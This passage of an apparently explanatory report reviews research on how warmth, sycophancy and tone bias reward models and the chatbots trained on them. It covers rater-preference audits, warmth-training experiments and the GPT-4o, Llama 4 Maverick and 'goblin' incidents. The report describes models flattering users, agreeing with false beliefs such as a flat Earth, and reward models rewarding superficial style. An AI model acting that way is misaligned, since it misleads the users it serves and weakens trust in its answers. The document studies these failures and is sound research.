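The example assumed that a reward model copies raters' preferences accurately. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

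They used 100 questions for each feature. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. Four reward models, all trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs, also scored the answers. The table shows how often people and reward models favoured the exaggerated version. The last column shows how a repair, described below, changed how often the reward models disagreed with the human majority.

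| Exaggerated feature | Favoured by people | Favoured by reward models | Change in disagreement after repair (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | −3.4 |
| Structure | About the same as the models | 89.5% | +4.7 |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | −17.1 |
| Vagueness | Much less than the models | About 61% | −22.8 |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly less than people | +3.8 |

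Before the repair, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

Only sycophancy bears directly on human-like presentation, and the reward models did not prefer flattering answers more often than people did overall. But their choices differed from the majority's on 40.6 per cent of pairs. Two judges choosing at random would differ on 50 per cent, so the reward models were only slightly better than chance at identifying which flattering answers people liked.

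The sycophantic rewrites also mix several cues. In one example, the flattering version of an answer about exercise begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and calls the benefits amazing. Because it adds praise, enthusiasm and agreement together, a change in its score cannot be attributed to any one of them.

Jargon and lists make an answer sound less like conversation. The reward models penalized jargon far less than people did. A language model trained on the reward models' scores might therefore sound less human than its users would like, even if no rater objected to a human-like manner.

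#### Where the exaggeration comes from

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the pairs used to train the four reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list-like structure, it was the preferred answer 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4 per cent of the time, close to the 55 per cent in the worked example. They conclude that standard training magnifies subtle patterns in the data.

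That explanation fits the results for jargon better than those for length. Their counts imply that the longer answer won only about 46 per cent of the time in this sample, yet the reward models favoured padded answers in 60 per cent of the test pairs. The preference for length must have come at least partly from another source, perhaps the language models on which the reward models were built. The reward models had few examples of sycophancy to learn from. The two answers differed in sycophancy in fewer than 6 per cent of the training pairs, and the flattering answer won slightly less than half of those.

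This makes it harder to predict a reward model's behaviour from its data alone. Even if human-like answers won half of the comparisons in a dataset, a reward model trained on it could still score them higher or lower than other answers.

#### Retraining on altered pairs

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature and kept the original preferred answer as the preferred one. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these new pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

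The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and their RewardBench scores barely changed. A single repair for length, jargon and vagueness together also worked. It cut how often the models favoured the jargon-filled answer from 47.5 to just over 23 per cent, close to the human figure, but lowered their RewardBench scores by about 0.9 per cent.

For sycophancy, disagreement between the reward models and people rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent after training on the new pairs. These pairs always put the flattering language in the losing answer, so the models learned to penalize it everywhere. The models had already favoured it slightly less often than people did, and the training widened that gap. The same could happen with warmth. People seem to welcome warmth more in some conversations than in others, and a reward model trained only on pairs where the warm answer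 loses would not learn the difference.

### Rewards for positive tone and penalties for claims of feelings

An audit of reward models trained on HH-RLHF comes closer to separating emotional tone from claims of personhood. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared two publicly available reward models from the OpenAssistant project. One had learned from three other datasets, and the other had learned from those three and HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled all 321,600 conversations in HH-RLHF for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, sentiment and anthropomorphism. The researchers then fitted this regression:

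reward = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + error

Each f is 1 if a conversation has the feature and 0 if it does not. Because α is the same for both conversations in a pair, the regression mainly compares two answers to one request. Each β, which Revel and colleagues call a feature imprint, is the number of points that a feature adds to the reward when the other labelled features stay the same. These βs are unrelated to the penalty in the worked example. Harmlessness had an imprint of −0.85 before training on HH-RLHF and 2.09 afterwards, on a scale where rewards ranged from about −8.5 to 6.2.

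After training, the reward model in the preprint *SEAL* (2024) gave extra reward for positive sentiment and penalized anthropomorphism. Its labelling instructions define an answer as anthropomorphic if the assistant identifies itself as human or suggests that it has consciousness or feelings. In this report's terms, the reward model penalized claims of personhood and rewarded a pleasant emotional tone. This fits Gros and colleagues' finding that people accepted sympathetic replies from a machine but often rejected its claims to live a human life.

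The penalty may reflect falsehood, brevity or a chatty style rather than human-likeness itself. Many claims of personhood are false, and the regression can separate the effects of falsehood and human-likeness only as well as GPT-4 Turbo labelled honesty. None of the 19 features measures length, so if answers that claim feelings tend to be short and chatty, the reward model may have penalized them for that instead.

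Revel and colleagues found a reward for positive sentiment, but Oprea and Bâra found a near-zero correlation in the same dataset. Revel and colleagues' method is better suited to detecting an effect of tone because it used GPT-4 Turbo to rate the sentiment of only the last reply and adjusted for harmlessness in the regression.

#### Rewording answers without changing their meaning

In a second test, Revel and colleagues instructed a language model to reword a random 1 per cent of the pairs, changing only vocabulary and grammar. The reward model's choice matched the human choice on 74 per cent of all the original pairs and 71 per cent of the reworded ones.

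Of the features tested, only changes in sentiment significantly predicted when the reward model would switch from agreeing with people to disagreeing. The odds of a switch were 1.13 times as high when the preferred answer had become less positive, and 1.12 times as high when the rejected answer had become more positive. (The paper's text describes the second case as a change in the preferred answer, but its notation refers to the rejected one.) These effects are small, since a 13 per cent increase in the odds would raise a 10 per cent chance of switching to about 11 per cent.

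This is still some of the most direct evidence that tone can change a reward model's score, since the instructions were to keep the meaning the same. Its main weakness is the sentiment label. Two smaller language models that labeled a sample of the same data agreed well with GPT-4 Turbo on harmlessness, but their agreement on sentiment was sometimes no better than chance.

### How tone compares with length, compliance and the source of an answer

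Reward models respond to many features at once, and *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) examined how much tone matters compared with the others. It used PRISM and Community Alignment, a newer dataset of preferences over chatbot answers. The answers in PRISM come from 21 models, while those in Community Alignment all come from one version of Llama.

For each dataset, the researchers trained the same small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of the data. Every preference pair appeared in 20 subsets and was left out of the other five. They could then calculate how much a reward model's success on a pair depended on having seen it:

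memorization = P(correct if the pair was in training) − P(correct if it was left out)

Here "correct" means that the reward model scores the answer the user preferred higher. The second probability matters most for human-like presentation, because the reward model scores new answers during reinforcement learning.

Verhoeven and colleagues then measured 84 features of each answer and trained a separate model to predict these probabilities from the differences between the two answers. They used SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it, to estimate how much each group of features contributed. The table gives the average size of each group's contribution on pairs left out of training. The figures have no natural unit, so they are best compared within a column.

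| Group of features | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answer | 0.44 | Same model throughout |
| Length and complexity (9 features) | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour (16) | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Emotion (28) | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Politeness (4) | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy (3) | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Anthropomorphism (1) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In PRISM, emotion had much less influence than length, compliance or the source of the answer. Whether an answer partly complied with the request contributed as much as all 28 emotion features together. But in Community Alignment, emotion had nearly as much influence as length and complexity. Answers from one model differ less in other ways, so tone may account for more of the remaining differences.

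The direction of the effects is less consistent. If a reward model is more often correct when the preferred answer shows more of a feature, it has probably learned to reward that feature. By this measure, the PRISM reward models rewarded expressions of approval and emotionally neutral text, while the Community Alignment models penalised both and rewarded excitement. The results for politeness were more consistent. The Community Alignment models rewarded polite answers, and the PRISM models were less accurate when the user had preferred the less polite answer.

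The anthropomorphism measure, AnthroScore, works similarly to HumT. It hides the first-person pronouns in an answer and uses a language model to estimate whether a pronoun for a living being or for a thing fits better. It contributed very little, partly because the two answers had different scores in only 29 per cent of PRISM pairs and 15 per cent of Community Alignment pairs. Even in those pairs, it typically ranked only about 31st among the individual features in PRISM and 15th in Community Alignment. Higher scores were slightly favoured in PRISM but slightly disfavoured in Community Alignment.

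AnthroScore's small contribution may understate how much reward models respond to human-like presentation, because the score depends on the words around "I" and misses a warm opening such as "Great question!" The PRISM analysis may also attribute part of the effect of a human-like manner to the model that wrote the answer, because each model has a characteristic tone. The PRISM reward models strongly favoured answers from particular models, in an order close to the users' own ranking. The analysis cannot separate the effect of competence on this preference from that of tone.

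Compliance is a similar confound. An automated search for differences between PRISM answers found that in some, the model identified itself as an AI. Reward models tended to pick the preferred answer correctly when it lacked this disclosure, even in pairs they had not seen before. They may have learned that people dislike being reminded that they are talking to a machine. But phrases like "As an AI" often introduce a refusal, and the reward models also favoured compliance.

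The data contain too few examples to say much about empathy. Of the 84 features, the closest to empathy was acknowledging the user's emotional state, and the two answers differed on it in fewer than 1 per cent of pairs in each dataset.

Emotion, length and most other text features contributed more on pairs left out of training than on training pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models memorize the exceptions in their training data and apply simple rules to new answers. A reward model may therefore appear discerning on familiar pairs but still reward superficial features during reinforcement learning.

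These small reward models had 1 billion parameters and agreed with users on only 63 per cent of pairs in PRISM and 69 per cent in Community Alignment. A less extensive test with 3 billion parameters gave similar results, but commercial reward models may be much larger. The researchers describe their results as associations, not causal effects.

### A direct test is still missing

None of these audits separates human-like presentation from confounds such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. Bharadwaj and colleagues' method could be adapted to do so, using separate sets of rewrites that add only warmth, only first-person wording or only a claim of feelings, while keeping those confounds the same within each pair. People would also need to judge the same pairs, since a reward model that favours warm answers may be copying their preferences accurately.

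Another approach is to build a reward model whose reasons can be inspected. In Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, the reward is a weighted sum of features that the researchers extract from a language model's internal activity:

reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here z is how strongly a feature is active in an answer and w is its weight. GPT-4o describes each feature based on the texts that activate it. One feature responds to calculations and programming and has a positive weight. If another responded to sympathetic openings, its weight would show directly whether the reward model scored them higher, and changing the weight would show how much the scores depended on them. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated such changes with features related to safety, not tone. The method would also require a feature that responds to sympathy alone, not to the longer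 or more agreeable answers in which sympathy often appears.

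## What happens to the models that are trained and released

A reward model's bias towards a style matters only if it changes the language model that people end up using. That effect is hard to trace in finished models because developers also set the tone on purpose, through example answers, rewards for a chosen personality and system prompts (standing instructions that the user doesn't see). They rarely publish how much each of these contributed. The available evidence comes from experiments in which researchers made models warmer, and from a few releases that went wrong so publicly that the companies explained what had happened.

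### Training models to sound warmer

For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 answers in a warmer style, instructing it to preserve their meaning and facts. They then trained five models to imitate the rewrites: Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama. After two passes through the data, the models' answers scored much higher than the original models' answers on Cheng and colleagues' measure of warmth, and human readers also found them warmer.

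Each model answered the same questions before and after this training. The questions had checkable answers and covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.4 points in a regression that adjusted for the model and the type of question.

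The researchers also repeated the questions with an extra sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, described their relationship to the model or suggested a wrong answer. The table shows the gap in errors between the warm models and the originals. The figures come from several regressions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Added to the question | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
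|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and closeness did not change the gap significantly. In the paper's example, a user says they feel down and that they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model expresses sympathy and replies, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

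The paper's abstract reports a much larger rise in errors, of 10 to 30 points. The averages for sadness and false beliefs barely reach 10 points, and the averages for the four types of question are all lower than that. A rise of 30 points must therefore come from particular combinations of model, question and added sentence. For an ordinary question with nothing added, 7.4 points is the better estimate.

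#### What the controls rule out

Ibrahim and colleagues found little sign that the extra training had damaged the warm models in some general way, which could have explained their additional mistakes. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, only the smallest Llama model did worse, losing 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, at 734 characters on average compared with 877, but adjusting for length reduced the rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

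The most informative control used the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The researchers trained Qwen-32B, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on these conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of the conditions. The comparison is weaker for GPT-4o, because training it to be cold was unstable and the researchers had to use smaller training steps.

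Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect than retraining the models to be warm. Errors still rose by as much as 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama when the user had stated a false belief.

No rater chose between answers at any stage of this training. The researchers decided that the models should be warmer, and GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The experiment therefore estimates how much accuracy models can lose when they are made warmer, but it is not evidence that human ratings produce such warmth. Training on ratings might offset some of the loss, because raters can mark down mistakes they notice, whereas a model that imitates warm examples gets no reward for being right.

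#### Warmth or retraining?

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) object that the experiment lacks a neutral comparison, a model trained on the same kind of conversations with the original answers. They assembled 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek on either the original answers or warm rewrites.

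Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by about 7 points on misconceptions, 7 on general knowledge and 5 on medicine after training on the unchanged answers. It fell by about 6, 7 and 5 points after training on the warm answers, so warmth added almost nothing to the loss from retraining. Shi and colleagues attribute this loss to a mismatch between the long, casual conversations in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests.

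This is a serious objection to attributing the whole 7.4 points to warmth, but it does not explain why training on cold answers did so little damage. Model size may be part of the reason. Shi and colleagues used Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion parameters, while the cold training involved much larger ones, and the only model that lost general knowledge in the earlier experiment was also an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Shi and colleagues also trained on almost ten times as many conversations. The cold rewrites were not neutral either, since they trained models to be direct, which may have protected them from errors that plain retraining would have caused.

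Retraining alone also doesn't easily explain the pattern of errors in the first experiment. A model that had only lost factual knowledge should do worse whatever the user's mood, but the gap widened for sad users and not for angry or happy ones. Shi and colleagues had little room to detect an increase in sycophancy on their own test, because their models already agreed with the user in about 94 to 96 per cent of cases before retraining.

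Another of their results suggests that constant warmth can make models less honest. They built a smaller training set from questions similar to those in the tests and wrote two sets of answers. One was warm throughout, and the other matched the tone to the subject, such as direct for mathematics and firm when the user was wrong. Training on this data hardly reduced accuracy on factual questions. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, honesty scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points for the uniformly warm models, and changed by −8, +20 and −6 points for those trained on the matched tone.

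Based on the two papers, some of the average rise in errors probably came from retraining itself. The evidence that warmth causes additional errors is stronger for cases where an accurate answer would disappoint someone. Warm training data may directly teach models to make these errors. The rewrites in the first experiment used validating language as well as sympathy and informal speech, and a model that learns to validate feelings may go on to validate beliefs.

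However, a model can become less sycophantic without becoming less warm. *FIGS* (2026) tested a system prompt that asked for proportionate warmth but also told the model to hold its position under pressure. The prompt cut GPT-6 Astra's rate of sycophancy from 27.4 to 8.2 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4 to 24.9 per cent, and the models acknowledged users' feelings at least as well as before. A prompt with a neutral tone reduced sycophancy by a further 5 to 18 percentage points on the four models tested, but those models more often failed to acknowledge what the user had disclosed. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result from retraining, which made models warmer and safer but slightly less accurate on a general knowledge test.

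### Llama 4 Maverick: one version for voters, another for the public

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena. The announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that version ranked just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but testers soon noticed that Meta had released a different model for download.

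The Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with prompts, answers and votes. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public version and had their AI annotator compare the two versions' answers on the traits they had used to study voters' preferences. A strength of 1 here would mean that the experimental version showed more of the trait in every pair.

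| Trait | Strength in the experimental version |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns ("I", "we", "you") | 0.94 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

These differences are very large. A strength of 0.95 for enthusiasm means the annotator found the experimental version more enthusiastic in at least 95 per cent of pairs. By comparison, the strongest preference that Findeis and colleagues found among Arena voters was 0.17. A developer who wants votes has reason to add a mildly popular trait to nearly every answer, and reinforcement learning can likewise turn a slight preference into a dominant style.

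The Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), and the Arena changed its policies. Meta described the version as "optimized for conversationality" and, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, defended it as an experiment in optimizing a model for chat. It is unclear from either statement how Meta trained the model. Meta could have used predicted votes as the reward, or just shown the model examples of enthusiastic answers.

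The public version did far worse when the Arena added it. A user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place, and AINews reports that several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, outperformed it. This suggests that a change of manner can greatly improve a model's ranking. But the experimental version's answers were longer, more heavily formatted, more enthusiastic and more personal, so its success can't be credited to human-like presentation alone. Its rank fell when the Arena's Sentiment Control analysis adjusted for style and tone together.

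### GPT-4o: when thumbs-up data became a reward

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

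OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

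A simple weighted sum illustrates how that could happen:

reward = w₁ × primary signal + w₂ × user feedback

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.8. If only the primary signal counts, the frank answer leads by 0.6. If the two signals are weighted equally, the frank answer scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.6, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though the primary signal has not changed.

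User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and in trials with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive response from users. If people tend to approve of agreeable answers, a trial that measures their approval has the same weakness as training that rewards it, and can't catch a model that has become too agreeable.

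OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, says that the company had tried to improve the model's default personality and had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is consistent with Kirk and colleagues' finding that people find a relationship-seeking manner most appealing at the start.

The episode is the clearest case of user ratings contributing to a change in a widely used model, but OpenAI calls its account an "early assessment" and says that the changes together "may have" tipped the balance. The update also included fresher data and changes to how ChatGPT uses its memory of a user, which in some cases made sycophancy worse. OpenAI has not published a comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without the thumbs-up signal. Its accounts also do not establish that people rewarded a human-like manner rather than agreement and praise.

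### The goblins: a rewarded style spreads

A reward for style can affect answers it was never meant for. For example, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. The company looked for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the increase came from an optional personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt told the model to be an enthusiastic and playful mentor.

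The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy answers therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as answers without that personality. OpenAI found that a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem in 76.2 per cent of the training datasets it checked.

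OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt. The company also describes a feedback loop in which the model's own answers containing goblins became examples for later training, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training by then and showed the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to Codex, its programming tool.

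Developers rather than raters chose this style, and the account does not link the reward for goblins to human judgements. The case is still relevant to ratings because a preference rewarded in one setting may affect how a model behaves in others. If users of a companion app reward a model for sounding devoted to them, it could also sound devoted when somebody asks it about tax. OpenAI could trace the spread because "goblin" is a rare word that is easy to count, but a gradual increase in sympathy would be much harder to notice.

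### Warmth after complaints

How warm ChatGPT should be remained unsettled after OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users found the new model cold. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Announces That It’s Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash* that just over 24 hours after announcing GPT-4o's retirement, the company promised to bring it back.

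OpenAI then made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", adding small touches such as "Good question". In its announcement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, the company claimed that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. If that is right, it is another sign that warmth can increase without increasing agreement with users. OpenAI did not publish the tests with the announcement, however. Three months later, users were complaining that GPT-5.1 was too familiar.

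These reversals help explain why Findeis and colleagues found the personality of ChatGPT models less stable over about a year than that of Claude or Gemini models. They are also a reason not to attribute the rise in relationship-seeking that Kirk and colleagues measured across 100 models to preference training alone. Public complaints are human feedback too, but a manager decides whether to change a model in response, and the complaints come from users who care enough to protest.

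### Being liked while errors go unnoticed

These cases raise a broader concern about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Raters might reward a model because they like it and miss its errors. Training would then strengthen the manner that hides those errors, and ratings would rise even as the answers got worse.

The evidence is strongest for the step from ratings to model behaviour, at least for agreement with users. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that answers matching a user's stated view often earn higher preference ratings and that optimizing for those ratings can reduce truthfulness. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o describes the same process in a product. There is no equally direct evidence for warmth without agreement.

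Approval can diverge from accuracy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had a system prompt telling it to put accuracy before agreement, two had prompts that made them mildly or strongly sycophantic, and an ordinary version had no such prompt. When a simulated user kept challenging the answers, accuracy was 81.9 per cent for the accuracy-first version, 59.6 per cent for the ordinary version and 8.7 per cent for the strongly sycophantic one. About 400 people then used one of the four versions, either to discuss a contested policy or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others.

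The sycophantic versions were not rated significantly higher than the ordinary one. If training rewarded answers according to ratings like these, making a blunt model more agreeable would increase its reward. Making an ordinary model sycophantic would not change its reward, even though its accuracy under pressure would fall sharply. However, the participants did not see that drop in accuracy, and opinions about a four-day working week have no correct answers, so the study does not show that people overlook a friendly model's mistakes.

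The strongest evidence that an answer's tone can hide its mistakes from raters is still Hosking and colleagues' experiment, in which crowdworkers missed most factual errors in assertive answers. Nobody has run the equivalent test with warm answers. In the warmth-training experiment, GPT-4o graded the answers, and people checked only a sample of its grades. Almost any rater would notice an answer agreeing that the Earth is flat, but some might miss a wrong drug dose in a kind reply.

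It is also unclear why warmer models make more errors, but Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. People often soften the truth to be kind, so a model could learn to do the same from ordinary human writing. Alternatively, raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training, and making a model warmer would then strengthen what it had already learned. All five models in the experiment had already been through their developers' training, so the results fit both explanations. Repeating the experiment on models without any preference training would help to distinguish them. If those models lost just as much accuracy, raters would be an unlikely cause.

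## Ways to limit the effect of human-like presentation on ratings

Developers can try to limit the effect by changing how people rate answers, changing how a model learns from the ratings, or having another AI model do the rating. Whether they should try depends on what it means when a rater prefers a warm answer.

### Preference or distortion?

On one view, liking warmth is a preference like any other. People who use a chatbot may want it to be pleasant, and a flat answer is not objectively better than a friendly one. *HUMT DUMT*, by Cheng and colleagues, cites research showing that people prefer more empathetic language when they want emotional support. If so, removing warmth from the ratings would replace users' preferences with those of the researchers.

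Critics make two objections. The first is that warmth distorts judgements of other qualities, for example by making a kind answer seem more accurate than it is. The second is that the preference for warmth is genuine but harmful. Cheng and colleagues argue that language implying closeness is insincere when it comes from a system without understanding or emotion, and that it can lead people to trust the system too much. Measuring preferences more accurately would address only the first objection.

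Coyne's three roles for raters help show when each view holds. If raters extend the designers' judgement, they should choose as the designers would, so a liking for warmth is a mistake if the designers want a neutral assistant and correct if they want a friendly one. If raters provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is right, any influence of tone is a distortion. If they provide evidence about what a community prefers, their liking for warmth is what the developer wants to measure, and it misleads only if the raters are unrepresentative or would choose differently after longer use.

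Coyne describes raters with authority as a "mini-legislature" whose choices count because of who they are, even if the designers disagree. A developer therefore could not dismiss their preference for warmth as noise. Coyne thinks raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena choose to take part, so they would not qualify.

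Coyne leaves tone mainly to the designers, perhaps with evidence about what customers like, because no tone is objectively correct and companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk to people. This is reasonable for a choice between a cheerful and a plain greeting, but less convincing if the cheerful tone makes users miss errors, because tone then affects whether their beliefs are true.

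A developer could test for distortion by pointing out a factual error in the answer a rater chose and asking the rater to choose again. Raters who still choose that answer presumably like it for other reasons. If raters change their minds more often about warm answers than about plain ones with the same error, the warmth probably helped hide the error.

The table lists the main options and what the closest evidence is about.

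| Option | Subject of the closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Written rules for raters | Claims of feelings and personhood |
| Training raters or rewording the question | Routes in a simple computer game |
| Expert raters | Length, formatting and formal language |
| Separate scales for accuracy and tone | Assertive answers and relationship-seeking models |
| Rewriting both answers in a neutral style | Edits that make text less human-like, without ratings before and after |
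| Ratings after longer use | Relationship-seeking models |
| Training on selected pairs | Human-like tone, measured by HumT |
| AI judges | Emotional tone |

### Written rules

Rules are easy to introduce, and Sparrow's rules about claiming to have feelings suggest that rules can work when raters can recognize a violation. Warmth is harder to regulate because it is a matter of degree. Raters told to ignore tone also have to notice an influence that may be largely automatic.

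Vague guidelines can make the data less consistent. OpenAI asked the raters for InstructGPT to ensure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne objects that this doesn't tell raters whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. One rater may think kindness is part of being helpful, while another may consider it irrelevant. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suspects it partly explains why raters so often disagree. A clearer guideline would state whose standard applies and include examples of friendly answers that raters should not prefer.

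Developers can also select raters who already agree with them. When choosing raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. This makes sense if raters are supposed to apply the designers' judgement to more answers, but it also brings the designers' taste in tone into the ratings.

### Training raters and rewording the question

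In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can change the standard that people apply when they compare two options. Participants judged routes in a delivery game rather than chatbot answers, so the experiments show how far training and wording can shift ratings in general but provide no direct evidence about warmth.

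Participants first learned how the game awards points, then compared pairs of short routes. In the paper's illustration, each move costs the vehicle 1 point, each coin earns 1 point and reaching the goal earns 50. There are two obvious ways to judge a route:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

regret = sum over all moves of [ V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ]

Partial return is the sum of the points (r) the vehicle earns along the route. Regret measures how many points the vehicle loses through bad moves. V*(s) is the best total still possible from position s, and Q*(s, a) is the best total still possible if the vehicle makes move a from there.

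Suppose one route goes three steps away from the goal and collects two coins, while another goes three steps straight towards the goal. The first has a partial return of −1 and the second −3, so a rater who looks only at points earned should prefer the first. But the detour adds six moves, three out and three back, for two coins, so its regret is 4, compared with 0 for the direct route. A rater who looks for good decisions should therefore prefer the second. A similar conflict arises if a rater enjoys a sympathetic answer but thinks the plain one gives better advice.

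In the first experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed each route's partial return to one group of 39 participants and its regret to another group of 43. A control group of 42 saw neither. Seeing either number shifted participants' choices towards that measure (p < 0.01), although nobody told them to use it. This is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could display the correct score would not need raters.

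The second experiment trained people to calculate either regret or partial return and gave them practice with feedback. With ten people in each group, both kinds of training changed choices in the intended direction (p < 0.01). Training on regret also improved the reward function that an algorithm learned from the choices, but training on partial return made it worse.

When other participants were trained and then judged routes in a new spaceship game, only the partial-return training significantly changed their choices. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game was too tiring. Participants who had learned to calculate regret reported more difficulty concentrating. Elaborate training could tire paid annotators too, especially if they have to apply it to many kinds of request.

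The third experiment varied only the question, with nine people in each group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but significant shift towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant shift towards regret.

In a follow-up, the researchers added tunnels that took the vehicle to a random place. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider how good a position each route led to. The question did not significantly increase use of that standard, but it significantly increased use of regret. The wording of a question can therefore influence raters in ways the developer did not intend.

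For chatbot ratings, a developer might replace "Which answer do you prefer?" with "Which answer would help the user more?" Kirk and colleagues' trial gives some reason to expect different ratings, since relationship-seeking raised likeability but not perceived helpfulness. However, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier findings that people sometimes override their own judgement when they know a system will learn from their answers. A question that mentions training might therefore lead raters to choose the manner they think an AI ought to have, which may not be the one that helps them most.

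### Expert raters

An expert is more likely to recognize a wrong answer, even when it is kindly written. A pharmacist, for example, can judge a dose without relying on tone. Coyne's distinction supports using experts for questions of fact but not for questions of taste, on which a pharmacist's opinion counts no more than anyone else's.

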